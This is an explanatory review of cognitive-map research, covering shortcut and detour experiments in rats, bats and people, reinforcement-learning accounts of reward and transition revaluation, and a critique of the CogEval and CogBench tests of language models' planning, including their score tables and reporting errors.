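Landmarks explain one of the best-known claims that insects have cognitive maps. In 1986 James Gould reported that honeybees trained at two feeding sites flew straight from one to the other. Other groups either failed to repeat this or succeeded only when the bees could see prominent landmarks near the second site from the first. A bee that sees such a landmark can fly towards it and then navigate as usual once it reaches familiar surroundings. Bennett makes the same objection to an experiment in which Emil Menzel carried chimpanzees around an enclosure while a second person hid food. The chimpanzees later took efficient routes of their own to the food, but they could have walked towards landmarks near each hiding place.

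Path integration is the most interesting of the three because, with a little memory, it can let an animal take new shortcuts as well as return home. Suppose an animal finds one food site 3 metres north of its nest and another 4 metres east of the nest. If it stores each site's direction and distance from the nest, it can subtract one vector from the other to find the direct route between the sites. The eastern site is 4 metres east and 3 metres south of the northern one, so this route is a straight line of √(4² + 3²) = 5 metres that the animal has never walked.

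Bouchekioua and Blaisdell (2021), in *Spatial inference without a cognitive map*, propose replacing the cognitive map with a model built on this basis. The model combines path integration with associative learning that can chain one learned association to another, and it produces new shortcuts and detours. Xu, Girardi-Schappo and colleagues, in *Shortcutting from self-motion signals reveals a cognitive map in mice*, conclude from similar behaviour that mice have a cognitive map. Their mice learned the locations of two food sites, mostly from their own movements, and then took a shortcut between them.

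Some of this disagreement is over the definition of a cognitive map. An animal that stores two sites as distances and directions from its nest has stored their positions, which makes a very small coordinate map. Bennett would not count this as a cognitive map, because he reserves the term for a powerful memory of landmarks. He thought the confusion over the term was bad enough that biologists should stop using it. The factual questions are how many places an animal can relate to one another in this way, and whether it can do so from a starting point it did not walk to.

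Path integration does not fit the original sunburst result very well. Errors build up as an animal tracks its own movement, so some rats should have missed the shortcut by one path and taken path 5 or 7. But fewer rats took those two paths combined than chance would predict.

### Bats, place cells and wormholes

The strongest behavioural evidence for new shortcuts now comes from bats. *Taking shortcuts in the study of cognitive maps* (Miller, 2021) discusses a 2020 study in which Lee Harten and colleagues tracked young fruit bats from their first flight. The bats took new shortcuts both inside their home ranges and when starting from outside them. Because the record began with the first flight, the researchers could check that a path was new, which Bennett had considered nearly impossible in the wild. In the same year, a second team tracking wild fruit bats also reported frequent shortcuts.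 Navigation by landmarks remains the hardest alternative explanation to exclude, since a bat high in the air can see a long way.

Brain recordings provide a different kind of evidence. They have identified three types of neuron that together look very much like the components of a coordinate map. Place cells, in the hippocampus, fire when an animal is in one particular spot, and John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel argued in 1978 that the hippocampus holds a cognitive map. Grid cells, in a neighbouring region, fire at regularly spaced points across an area and tend to keep their spacing and orientation from one environment to another. Head-direction cells fire when the animal faces a particular way.

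It is less certain whether the rat uses them to choose a path. In the only recordings from a sunburst maze, Gary Muir and Jeffrey Taube tracked head-direction cells in four rats over 16 tests. The cells' preferred directions shifted by less than one degree on average between training and test, so the rats' sense of direction was intact. But the rats averaged 5.5 errors each and chose the shortcut first only once. Nobody has recorded place cells in this maze.

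Place cells also seem not to encode which places are connected, though an animal needs this information to navigate. In an earlier experiment with colleagues, Duvelle and Grieves recorded place cells while rats moved among four connected rooms, and changed which rooms the rats could pass between. The rats adapted their routes. Their place cells distinguished the four rooms, even though the rooms had the same shape, but did not respond specifically to the changed connections. If this holds generally, the cells they recorded store where places are, and the rat must keep track of open doors in some other way. The rat would then have both kinds of map, one for positions and one for links.

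The best evidence that people represent space as a graph comes from a virtual hedge maze with invisible wormholes, which Warren and colleagues reported in 2017. When someone walks a loop back to the start, their movements normally cancel out, but they don't if the loop passes through a wormhole. No flat map can therefore reproduce all the maze's distances and turns, although a labelled graph can. Baumann and Mallot's distorted coordinate map predicted the walkers' headings just as well as the graph did, so the experiment is stronger evidence against an accurate map of positions than against position maps in general. Wilson and Wilson's participants could point to the goal and draw the maze, so they seem to have known at least roughly where places were.

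### What a shortcut test has to rule out

The experiments above went wrong in fairly specific ways, and each suggests a condition for a better test.

1. The subject has never taken the shortcut or explored it. Dudchenko and Grieves's rats show how much an earlier unrewarded visit can change the result.
2. Nothing that the subject can see, hear or smell from the choice point marks the goal. Experimenters can check this by moving likely cues, as later researchers did with the lamp.
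3. The subject cannot get the answer by tracking its own movement alone. One way to arrange this is to carry it to a new starting point without letting it follow the journey.
4. The shortcut is not also the path that habit or the apparatus favours. In one of the few sunburst studies to find a preference for the shortcut, that path was also right next to the trained one, and a second group of rats in the same study mostly took the neighbour on the other side. An untrained group would show which paths the apparatus itself makes attractive.
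5. The experimenter records the first choice under a rule fixed in advance. Three and a half minutes of exploration leave too much room for other explanations.

These conditions are hard to meet at once. A shortcut counts only if it is new, but rats often respond to new surroundings by exploring or freezing instead of heading for food. One partial solution is to keep the extra paths visible but blocked throughout training, so that only the opportunity to use them is new.

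A test that meets all five conditions does not by itself show which kind of map the subject has. If the new route uses familiar links in a new order, as in Tolman and Honzik's detour, a graph map is enough. The subject needs positions, or at least links labelled with distances and angles, only when the route crosses ground where it knows no links.

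## Reward and transition revaluation

In reinforcement learning, reward revaluation means changing the rewards while the connections stay the same, as when Blodgett's experiment introduced food into a maze that the rats already knew. Transition revaluation means changing only the connections, as when Tolman and Honzik blocked a path that their rats already knew. According to *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, researchers traditionally took success on either test as a sign of planning with an internal model. Comparing the two is more informative, because one kind of learner can adapt to new rewards but not to new connections.

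The six-room maze is small enough to work this out by hand. From the lobby, rooms 1, 3 and 5 lead to 10 dollars, and rooms 2, 4 and 6 lead to 50. The discount factor γ is 1 here for simplicity, so later rewards count in full.

### Three learners in one maze

A model-free learner stores only how good each state or action has proved. It usually learns these values through the temporal-difference update. After each move from state s to state s′, it computes a prediction error δ, the gap between the value it had stored for s and what it has just found:

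δ = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the stored value moves. Suppose α is 0.5 and every value starts at 0. On the first walk through rooms 2, 4 and 6, only room 6 gains value, rising to 25. On the second walk, room 4 rises to 12.5, because it now leads to a room with some value. On the third, room 2 rises to 6.25. After many walks, all three rooms are worth 50, and rooms 1, 3 and 5 are worth 10.

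Value therefore moves back one room at a time, and only when the learner walks from one room to the next. In the reward test, the learner repeatedly starts in room 3, walks into room 5 and finds 100 dollars there, until the values of both rooms rise to 100. Room 1 stays at 10 because the learner has not walked from room 1 to room 3 since the change. In the lobby, it compares 10 with 50 and wrongly picks room 2. In the transition test, room 3 now leads to room 6 and room 4 to room 5. The value of room 3 rises to 50 and that of room 4 falls to 10, but rooms 1 and 2 keep their old values, so the learner picks room 2 again.

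A model-based learner stores the transitions and the rewards separately and works out values when it has to choose:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′) ]

The maximum means that each value is calculated as if the learner will take the best action a in every later state. In the reward test, the learner changes one stored number, the reward in room 5. Working back from there, it calculates 100 for room 1 and 50 for room 2, so it picks room 1. In the transition test, it changes two stored links and calculates 50 for room 1 and 10 for room 2, so it picks room 1 again.

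The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, is in between. It is a stored table M of how often the learner expects to visit each state after each other state, with later visits discounted:

M(s, s′) = E[ Σ γᵗ 1(sₜ = s′) | s₀ = s ]

The sum runs over moves t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and 1(sₜ = s′) equals 1 if the learner is in s′ after t moves and 0 otherwise. The learner also stores the reward R in each state, and multiplies the two to get values:

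V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′), or V = MR for short

After training, the row of M for room 1 has a 1 under rooms 1, 3 and 5 and a 0 under the others. In the reward test, R for room 5 becomes 100, so room 1 is immediately worth 100 and the learner picks it.

The transition test defeats it. The learner can update M with a rule much like the one for values, where 1ₛ is a row with a 1 under state s and 0 elsewhere:

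M(s, ·) ← M(s, ·) + α[ 1ₛ + γM(s′, ·) − M(s, ·) ]

This rule changes only the row for the state that the learner has just left. Walks from rooms 3 and 4 therefore correct the rows for those rooms and leave the rows for rooms 1 and 2 as they were:

| Row of M after the transition test | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 | Room 5 | Room 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From room 1 (out of date) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
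| From room 2 (out of date) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| From room 3 (corrected) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| From room 4 (corrected) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The table is now inconsistent, since it predicts that room 1 leads to room 3 and then to 10 dollars, but that room 3 leads to 50 dollars. The learner does not detect this because in the lobby it reads only the rows for rooms 1 and 2. Those rows give 10 and 50 dollars, so it picks room 2.

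| Learner | Reward test: value of room 1, room 2 | Choice | Transition test: value of room 1, room 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 10, 50 | Room 2 (wrong) | 10, 50 | Room 2 (wrong) |
| Successor | 100, 50 | Room 1 (right) | 10, 50 | Room 2 (wrong) |
| Model-based | 100, 50 | Room 1 (right) | 50, 10 | Room 1 (right) |

*Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) explains the differences as a trade-off between flexibility and computational effort. An agent with a full model can predict almost anything about the future, given enough time. Stored predictions are quicker to use but cover only certain questions. The successor learner needs one weighted sum to evaluate each option, but it has to store a number for every pair of states. For six rooms, that is 36 numbers, compared with six for the model-free learner.

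### What this means for Tolman's rats

*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* simulated both tests in mazes modelled on Tolman's. In the latent learning version, the successor learner first wandered at random. The experimenters then placed it several times directly at the goal, where it found a reward. When they returned it to the start, it took the shortest path to the goal. A model-free learner failed, even though the simulation let it look one step ahead.

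Buxton did almost exactly this with rats in 1940. The rats' success is good evidence that they were not purely model-free learners, but it does not show that they had stored which place connects to which, because a table of expected visits would have been enough.

For the detour, the experimenters placed the simulated learner next to a new barrier so it could learn that the way was closed. Back at the start, the successor learner still headed for the barrier. Most of Tolman and Honzik's rats took the right detour, which suggests they had more than this table. However, the rats had run into the block and walked back from it, so they could have updated their predictions on the way. Starting the subject beside the change, as in the simulation, is a cleaner test.

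de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, compared rats, people and simulated learners in a maze whose obstacles kept changing. The paths of both species were most like those of a successor learner, and people's paths also had some features of model-based planning. This is evidence about how subjects move through a changing maze over many runs, which is not the same as a first choice after one change.

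### Devaluation and the two-step task

Two older tests provide most of the evidence that animals and people plan. One is outcome devaluation, a form of reward revaluation used with rats. A rat learns to press a lever for food. Away from the lever, the experimenter then makes the food less attractive, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill or making it ill after it eats. The rat then gets access to the lever again, but pressing no longer brings food. A rat that connects the lever with that particular food should press less, while a rat that has stored only how rewarding pressing was should keep pressing.

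Rats can adjust in this way, but may stop doing so after long training. Damage to the dorsomedial striatum also prevents the adjustment. Response learning in the cross maze depends mainly on the neighbouring dorsolateral striatum, and rats with damage there keep adjusting even after long training. Researchers have usually taken these results as evidence for separate planning and habit systems. Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, point out that a successor learner would also pass the test, because only the value of the outcome has changed.

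*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced the two-step task, the most widely used test for people. On each trial, the participant first chooses option A or B. Option A leads to a green screen 70% of the time and a yellow one 30% of the time, and B does the reverse. On either screen, the participant then chooses between two more options, each of which may give a reward. The chances of a reward drift slowly over the session.

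The most informative trials are those in which the participant chooses A, gets the less likely yellow screen, and wins there. A model-free learner then becomes more likely to choose A again, because a win followed it, while a model-based learner becomes more likely to choose B, which usually leads to the yellow screen. If the best option wins 40% of the time on the green screen and 60% on the yellow one, the chance of winning is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46 after choosing A and 0.54 after choosing B.

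Researchers score the task by how often people repeat their opening choice. They attribute a general tendency to repeat it after a win to model-free learning. If the effect of a win depends on whether the screen was the common or the rare one, they attribute this to planning. Daw and colleagues found both influences in people's choices and in signals from the ventral striatum, which they had expected to reflect model-free learning alone. More recent results are similar. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* reported an average weight on planning of 0.63, on a scale from 0 (purely model-free) to 1 (purely model-based).

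These scores do not reliably measure planning, because other kinds of learners can produce similar ones. A successor learner would look model-based, since it knows which screen usually follows each option and can combine this with the latest rewards. Even a model-free learner can imitate a planner if it treats "I won on the yellow screen last time" as part of its current state. Over many trials, trial and error will teach it to choose B in that state out of habit, without ever using the odds of reaching either screen.

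*Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* raises the opposite doubt, that the supposedly model-free part of behavior may not be model-free. A person who repeats the same two-action sequence after a win could produce much the same pattern. The original task also gave people little reason to plan, because planning hardly raised their winnings. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* therefore included data from a newer version in which planning paid better.

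Participants may also know the structure before they start. In *How Accumulated Real Life Stress Experience and Cognitive Speed Interact on Decision-Making*, the instructions described the transition probabilities in detail, and people then had 50 practice trials. This version tests whether people use a structure they have been told about, not whether they can discover one.

### People are better with new rewards than with new links

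These tests all rely on changes in reward, so none of them separates a successor learner from a model-based one. In 2017 Ida Momennejad, who later tested language models with a different group, published two experiments that also changed the links between states.

The first used the picture-sequence design described earlier and swapped either the two rewards or the two final pictures. *Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences* (Geerts, Stachenfeld and Burgess, 2019) describes the design with rewards of 1 and 10 dollars. After either swap, the opening picture that used to lead to 10 dollars leads to 1, and the one that used to lead to 1 leads to 10. This makes the comparison between the two swaps fairer than the one in the six-room maze, where the reward test makes room 1 worth 100 and the transition test makes it worth 50.

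Each participant played 20 games: eight with swapped rewards, eight with swapped links and four with no change. Before and after the change, they rated which opening picture led to more money. The researchers recruited 69 people and analysed the ratings of 58, after excluding those who did not learn the task in time or paid too little attention.

People's ratings shifted significantly more after the rewards changed than after the links changed. They still shifted much more after the links changed than in the games with no change, where they hardly moved. People got better with practice, but there was no sign that the gap between the two tests closed. They took longest to answer after the links changed.

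None of the three learners matches people's results on its own. The model-free learner would fail both tests, and the model-based learner would do equally well on both. The successor learner would fail completely when the links changed, but people did not.

### Hybrids, replay and uncertainty

Momennejad's team explained the result with a hybrid that averages the values of a successor learner and a model-based learner. With equal weights in the six-room maze, the hybrid values room 1 at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 dollars after the transition change, and room 2 also at 30. Before the change, it valued room 2 at 40 dollars more than room 1, so it has adapted halfway. In the reward test, both learners value room 1 at 100, so the hybrid adapts fully. The hybrid also fits people's slow answers after a change of links, if people plan more when their stored predictions are out of date. However, an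 average with adjustable weights can fit many patterns, and the team presented it only as a rough stand-in for how several systems might interact.

Replay can produce the same flexibility without planning at the moment of choice. A learner with replay stores its moves and replays them between decisions. Suppose that, after the transition test, the successor learner replays the old move from room 1 to room 3. Its row for room 3 now predicts room 6, so the update shifts its row for room 1 towards room 6 as well. With enough replays, the learner values room 1 at 50 and room 2 at 10.

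Even a model-free learner can pass both tests through replay, because replaying the move from room 1 to room 3 moves the value of room 1 towards the current value of room 3. In the simulations in *Predictive representations*, when there is too little time for replay, the successor learner still passes the reward test, while the model-free learner fails every test. Experimenters could therefore tell the two apart by shortening the rest period after the change or filling it with a distracting task.

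A learner that replays the move from room 1 to room 3 must have stored that link in some form. Its correct choice is therefore reasonable evidence that it has a graph map, but not that it searched the map when choosing.

The learner that Geerts and colleagues describe uses a Kalman filter, which tracks how uncertain each estimate is and which estimates tend to vary together. It needs neither replay nor a separate list of links. During training, the predictions from room 1 and from room 3 change together, so when the learner later finds that room 3 leads to room 6, it also raises its prediction of reaching room 6 from room 1. In a simulation of the 2017 experiment, it adapted partly to the changed links, as people had. The method takes a lot of storage. For six rooms, M has 36 entries, and the table of how they vary together has 36 × 36, or 1,296.

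### Policy revaluation

A simpler explanation of the 2017 result is that people have a model but learn new links more slowly than new rewards. Suppose a model-based learner in the six-room maze updates its rewards at a rate of 0.9 and its links at 0.1. One visit to room 5, which now holds 100 dollars, raises its estimate for that room from 10 to 91 dollars, so it passes the reward test. After three walks through each changed door, it still gives only a 27% chance that room 3 leads to room 6. It therefore values room 1 at about 21 dollars and room 2 at about 39, and fails the transition test because it still prefers room 2.

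One argument Momennejad's team had against this was that people in the first experiment learned the changes in the later part of the sequences about equally fast in both conditions. In the second experiment, the team added policy revaluation, in which changed rewards alter the best move at a later state, making stored predictions based on the old moves misleading.

To show this, suppose room 3 of the six-room maze also opens into a room 7 with an empty chest. During training the learner always goes from room 3 to room 5, because 10 dollars is better than nothing, so M predicts no visits to room 7 from room 1. The experimenter then puts 100 dollars in room 7 and starts the learner in room 3 so that it can find the money. The successor learner records the new reward correctly but multiplies it by 0 expected visits, so its value for room 1 stays at 10 and it wrongly picks room 2. The model-based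 learner picks room 1, and so does the learner that is slow to update links, because no link has changed.

If slow learning of links caused the gap, people should therefore do about as well on policy revaluation as on reward revaluation. In the online experiment, participants moved a character through the rooms of a castle. They made 39 training runs in each condition and then a single test choice. Of 115 people, 88 learned the task well enough to be included in the analysis.

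| Condition | Odds of switching the opening choice, compared with no change |
|---|---|
| Reward revaluation | About 22 times as high |
| Policy revaluation | About 12 times as high |
| Transition revaluation | About 10 times as high |

Policy revaluation was significantly harder than reward revaluation and not detectably different in difficulty from transition revaluation. A learner that uses stored predictions should show this pattern, and it is evidence against a model-based learner that is merely slow to update the links between states. But each person made only one choice per condition, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the policy and transition tests.

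### A larger study with a different result

Musial and colleagues ran an extended version of the castle task with 520 people, half of them high-risk drinkers. Participants looked for cash in a virtual apartment or for drinks in a virtual bar. The task had ten states and four paths, and each person made five test choices in each condition, without feedback.

People again did much better with new rewards than with new links. Among the 130 low-risk drinkers in the apartment task, switching was no more common after a change of links than when nothing relevant had changed, although the hybrid, replay and Kalman learners all predict some success with new links. People did about as well on policy revaluation as on reward revaluation, which contradicts the 2017 result and makes the slow model-based learner plausible again.

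Musial and colleagues prefer the explanation that people store successor predictions based on random moves instead of their own habits. In the maze with room 7, such a learner predicts that room 3 leads to room 5 half the time and to room 7 half the time. When the 100 dollars appear in room 7, the value of room 1 becomes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 55, just above that of room 2. The learner still fails the transition test because its row for room 1 predicts the old rooms. People could have formed such predictions because the first four trials made them take each of the four paths once.

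This explanation fitted people's choices slightly better than the slow model-based learner did. People also answered faster on average after the links changed (552 milliseconds) than after the rewards changed (599 milliseconds), whereas someone working through a model should be no faster after the links change. In the 2017 experiment, however, people were slower after the links changed. Musial and colleagues proposed the random-move learner after seeing the results, and they acknowledge that their data cannot rule out the slow model-based learner.

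The setting also mattered. The advantage of new rewards over new links was smaller in the bar version than in the apartment version for both groups of drinkers, and people's choices looked more model-free. The two versions had the same structure, so a person's success on one version of a revaluation test may not predict how they do on another.

Musial and colleagues suggest giving people more experience of the changed links before the test. The extra experience would not help a successor learner that never starts from the beginning, but the slow model-based learner in the six-room maze would switch to room 1 after seven walks through each changed door.

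## Revaluation, shortcut and detour tests given as text

Researchers gave language models the two-step task before they tried any test in which the links change. The models in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier, before reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before every answer. Their scores are therefore not a guide to what current models can do. The results are still useful for judging the tests, because a prompt that did not distinguish using a map from following a memorised route in 2023 still does not.

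### The two-step task with language models

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, presented the two-step task to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, as a story about space travel. The model first chose a spaceship to take it to one of two planets, then chose an alien there to trade with and received treasure or junk. As in the original task, the first choice sometimes had the less likely result, and the spaceship went to the other planet. After each choice, a program added the outcome to the prompt so that the model had a record of earlier rounds.

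Binz and Schulz ran 200 games of 20 rounds. GPT-3 became less likely to choose the same spaceship again after finding treasure on the planet it had not aimed for, and more likely to after finding junk there. A model-based learner does this, but so does a successor learner. Binz and Schulz also warned that the result might change if they altered the program that wrote the prompts. Their concern was reasonable, since reordering the four cards in a famous logic puzzle had turned GPT-3's right answer into a wrong one.

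In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) ran seven psychology experiments, including the two-step task, on 35 models. They scaled the scores so that a random agent would score 0 and the average person 1. The proprietary models that could solve the two-step task looked at least as model-based as people, and GPT-4 looked considerably more so. Larger models also looked more model-based, but this finding depends on uncertain figures for model size. Coda-Forno and colleagues put GPT-4 at 1,760 billion parameters, although OpenAI had not disclosed its size. They put Anthropic's Claude 1 at 100 billion, while Momennejad and colleagues put it at 52 billion.

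The score also depended heavily on the prompt, so it reflects the model and the prompt together. Telling five of the models to break the problem into steps raised it by 65% on average. Adding two sentences that told them to take a step back and work out the relevant principles first raised it by 119%.

*S1CogBench* (2026) includes the task among 24 cognitive experiments. The standard version changes only the rewards, so a high score cannot show that a model would handle new links.

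### The design of CogEval

In 2023, Momennejad and colleagues wrote what they believed were the first text versions of the tests with changing links. Their method, CogEval, is a protocol for testing any mental ability. Researchers define the ability, write several tasks that need it, vary the features that should not matter, and repeat everything many times.

They took six graphs from experiments on people. Three of them were community graphs, which consist of densely linked clusters joined by few links.

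| Graph | States | Structure |
|---|---|---|
| Short lines | 7 | The six-room maze and its lobby |
| Tree | 7 | Paths that branch and never rejoin |
| Long lines | 13 | The six-room maze at twice the depth, with moves that depend partly on chance |
| Three clusters | 15 | Dense clusters with few links between them |
| Four clusters | 16 | Clusters with more routes from one to another |
| Largest community graph | 21 | Clusters again |

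Each graph could appear as numbered rooms, as places with no numerical order, or as people who know one another. In a Microsoft Research podcast, Momennejad described the social version as friends passing along a message. If two friends stop talking, the message has to take a detour, and if two others become close, it can take a shortcut. The paper also mentions a fourth kind of material, relations between objects, but its statistical analysis includes only the first three.

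Five of the 15 task conditions required a route through an unchanged graph. The route had to take one step, two steps, three steps or any number of steps, or lead to the most reward. Two other conditions changed the rewards and two changed the links. Four tested shortcuts and two tested detours, some of them with teleportation.

Momennejad and colleagues used three temperatures (0, 0.5 and 1). They planned to collect 30 responses per condition and temperature from each of the three OpenAI models, and one from each of the other five models, which they could not query automatically. Their supplement shows less even numbers, with 1 to 30 repeats per combination of model, temperature, graph, material and condition, and an average of 7.1. The plan would have given an average of about 12 if all eight models were tested on the same combinations.

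### The shortcut and detour prompts

The six-room follow-ups that move the money or the doors are fairly clear, though a very literal reader might wonder whether a chest still holds money after someone has opened it. The shortcut and detour prompts have bigger problems.

In the ordinary shortcut prompt, a new door in the lobby opens into room 7, which leads straight to room 6, where the 50 dollars are. The model must then say which room off the lobby puts the player on the path that makes the most money. The intended answer is room 7, because that path is shorter. But the old path through rooms 2 and 4 ends at the same 50 dollars, and the question does not mention length, so "room 2" would be scored as wrong even though it correctly answers the question.

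In the teleportation version, a portal in the lobby leads to any room. The model only has to identify room 6 as the one with the most money. It doesn't have to use any of the links between rooms, so success is not evidence of any kind of map.

In the ordinary detour, a new room 7 opens off the lobby and leads through room 8 to room 6. The player sets out on the old path and finds the last door blocked. The correct choice is room 7, and the prompt has just described the whole path from there. Tolman and Honzik's rats also knew all their paths in advance, but they had to recognise that one block had closed two of them. The six-room detour doesn't require that inference, because only one familiar path led to the money. A model can pass by switching to the only other path to room 6 described in the prompt.

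In the other detour prompt, room 7 leads through room 8 to room 9, from which the player can teleport anywhere. This is harder because the model has to combine the information about the teleporter with what it knows about where the money is. But the new path again appears in the prompt immediately before the question.

### What the models scored

A model's score was the share of questions in a dialogue that it answered correctly. The table gives average scores for four of the models across graphs, materials and temperatures. Davinci-003 was an older OpenAI model.

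| Condition | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Davinci-003 | Claude 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step path | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Two-step path | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| Three-step path | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Path of any length | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Path to the most reward | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Reward revaluation | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Policy revaluation | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
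| Transition revaluation | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Transition revaluation with chance | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Shortcut | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Shortcut, reasoning prompt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| Teleport shortcut | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Teleport shortcut, reasoning prompt | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Detour | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Teleport detour | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.37 |

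GPT-4 scored highest overall, and its scores fell steadily as the paths got longer. The smaller open models mostly scored below 0.4. For example, Alpaca, with 7 billion parameters, scored 0.27 on one-step paths and 0.06 on three-step paths.

GPT-4 did slightly better after changes in reward (0.67) than after changes in links (0.60). A successor learner would pass the first test and fail the second, so this small gap does not suggest that GPT-4 relies on stored predictions. Its score was by far the lowest on policy revaluation, at 0.21, and no model exceeded 0.28 on that test. Policy revaluation was not clearly the hardest test in either of the human studies that included all three. This difference between GPT-4 and humans is weak evidence, because the paper describes the policy condition only as a change in rewards that calls for a new policy, and the average for that condition may come from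 a different mix of graphs than the others.

The paper also doesn't report what random guessing would score, so its middling scores are hard to interpret. In the six-room maze, a model that picked one of the two doors at random would score 0.5 on both revaluation tests. In a community graph, a randomly guessed route would almost never be correct. An average of 0.60 could therefore mean near-perfect answers on some graphs and failure on others, or results little better than guessing on the easy graphs.

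Some scores make little sense as measures of a single ability. Davinci-003 managed three-step paths far more often than two-step paths. A prompt that encouraged reasoning raised GPT-4's score on ordinary shortcuts from 0.56 to 1.00 but lowered davinci-003's from 0.49 to 0.09. The same kind of prompt did not change GPT-4's score on teleport shortcuts, which should be easier. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both scored exactly 0.50 on these, with no variation between runs. This suggests that the figure comes from very few prompts and may depend on one question that both models always got wrong.

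### Errors in the paper

The published paper is inconsistent about the number of models. The abstract lists eight, the methods section and a table caption refer to ten, and the score table has nine columns. The ninth column is for Pythia, a 20-billion-parameter model that the methods section does not mention.

The caption of the score table also describes the wrong measure, a score that reaches 1 when a model's answer matches that of Leiden, an algorithm for finding clusters in graphs. That score comes from a separate experiment in the supplement, in which GPT-4 sorted the 15 states of a graph into clusters. In the score table, a 1 means the model answered every question correctly.

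The second number in each cell is almost certainly a standard deviation, although the caption labels it a standard error. Momennejad also called these numbers standard deviations in a note to the Microsoft Research interview. GPT-4's three-step score, for example, is 0.55 with a second number of 0.38. If 0.38 were the standard error over 30 runs, the standard deviation would be 0.38 × √30, or about 2.1, which is impossible for scores between 0 and 1. If the numbers are standard deviations, the standard errors are much smaller, and the averages more precise, than the caption implies.

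### What affected performance

Momennejad and colleagues used logistic regression to work out which factors mattered. Leaving out the interactions, their model was

log( p / (1 − p) ) = b₀ + b(model) + b(graph) + b(material) + b(temperature) + b(condition)

where p is the probability of a correct answer and each b is a number that the analysis estimates. Adding b to the right-hand side multiplies the odds of success by e to the power b. GPT-4's estimate was 1.25, for example, which multiplies the odds by about 3.5.

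The graph explained the most variation, followed by the model and the condition. The material had a smaller effect, and temperature had no detectable effect. There were also strong interactions, so a condition that was hard on one graph could be easy on another. Compared with numbered rooms, and other things being equal, the estimated odds of success were about 1.8 times as high with people and 0.3 times as high with places that had no order. The researchers had suspected beforehand that the numbering helped, which may explain the lower odds with unordered places but not the higher odds with people.

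A graph's size did not determine how hard it was. The models did worse on the 7-state tree than on the 13-state lines, and worse on the three-cluster graph than on the slightly larger four-cluster graph, which has more routes between clusters.

These broad conclusions are probably safe, but the statistics are less precise than they look. The text and the table give different values for the effect of the material, and the supplement's text gives different values again for several factors. The analysis also treats repeated answers to one prompt as separate evidence, although at temperature 0 they may be nearly identical. Momennejad and colleagues used the same data to choose which factors to keep and to calculate significance, which tends to make results look more certain than they are.

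### Invented links, loops and needless steps

GPT-4 and the other models failed worst on community graphs. They used doors that did not exist, went in loops when asked for the shortest path, and took several steps to reach a room next door. More than 20% of GPT-4's four-step plans included a nonexistent door. When the goal was one cluster away, GPT-4 found the shortest path in none of 30 runs at temperature 0, and in at most 10% of runs at the higher temperatures.

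Taking an unnecessarily long route is a less serious error than using a link that doesn't exist. As Momennejad pointed out in the interview, a model that takes a long route still reaches the goal. It has followed real links and only failed to find the shortest route, whereas a model that moves between unconnected places has got the structure wrong, at least at that step.

Momennejad and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 would do better if its prompt described a search method. One version described breadth-first search, which checks every state one step away, then every state two steps away, and so on until it finds the goal, so the first path it finds is a shortest one. The other described depth-first search, which follows one branch as far as it goes before backing up, and may find a longer path first.

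Both search descriptions helped GPT-4 count the clusters at the two lower temperatures. They also helped it find short paths within a cluster, with breadth-first search working best at temperature 0. For goals one cluster away, only breadth-first search at temperature 0.5 helped, and only slightly. The prompt explained the methods in general terms without a worked example, and nothing required the model to list visited states. The result shows that GPT-4 could not reliably carry out a correct search from a description on these graphs, not that it failed after carrying one out.

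In a supplementary clustering experiment, Momennejad and colleagues gave GPT-4 graphs with three clusters of five states and varied how many links each cluster had. GPT-4 identified the clusters well when they were dense and poorly when they were sparse, though in the main experiment it had struggled with dense clusters. They took the inconsistency as further evidence that the model did not understand the structure. A simpler explanation is that extra links inside a cluster make its boundary easier to identify but make finding a route harder, because there are more paths to consider.

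### The argument that the models had no map

Momennejad and colleagues argue that a subject with a cognitive map can combine separate links into a route it was never given. Asking for such a route is a fair test of whether a subject can use a map, but success also requires planning. GPT-4's failures on community graphs could therefore mean that it had no map, or that it had one and searched it badly.

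When asked, the models could list which rooms connected to which, but they failed to combine those links into valid routes. Momennejad and colleagues treat this as evidence of missing understanding. It could equally be evidence that GPT-4 had a map and failed at planning, because a graph map is a stored list of links. The listing test can't distinguish these explanations, since the links were also in the prompt and a model can copy them out without storing them.

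Momennejad and colleagues also argue that a model that understood structure should not do well on one graph and badly on another of similar size. But any search gets harder as the number of possible paths grows, so a model with a good map and a poor search would also struggle most in the clusters. The argument also needs a comparison with people, and they acknowledge that they had no human scores for the same prompts. A person might easily get lost after reading a list of links among 15 rooms only once.

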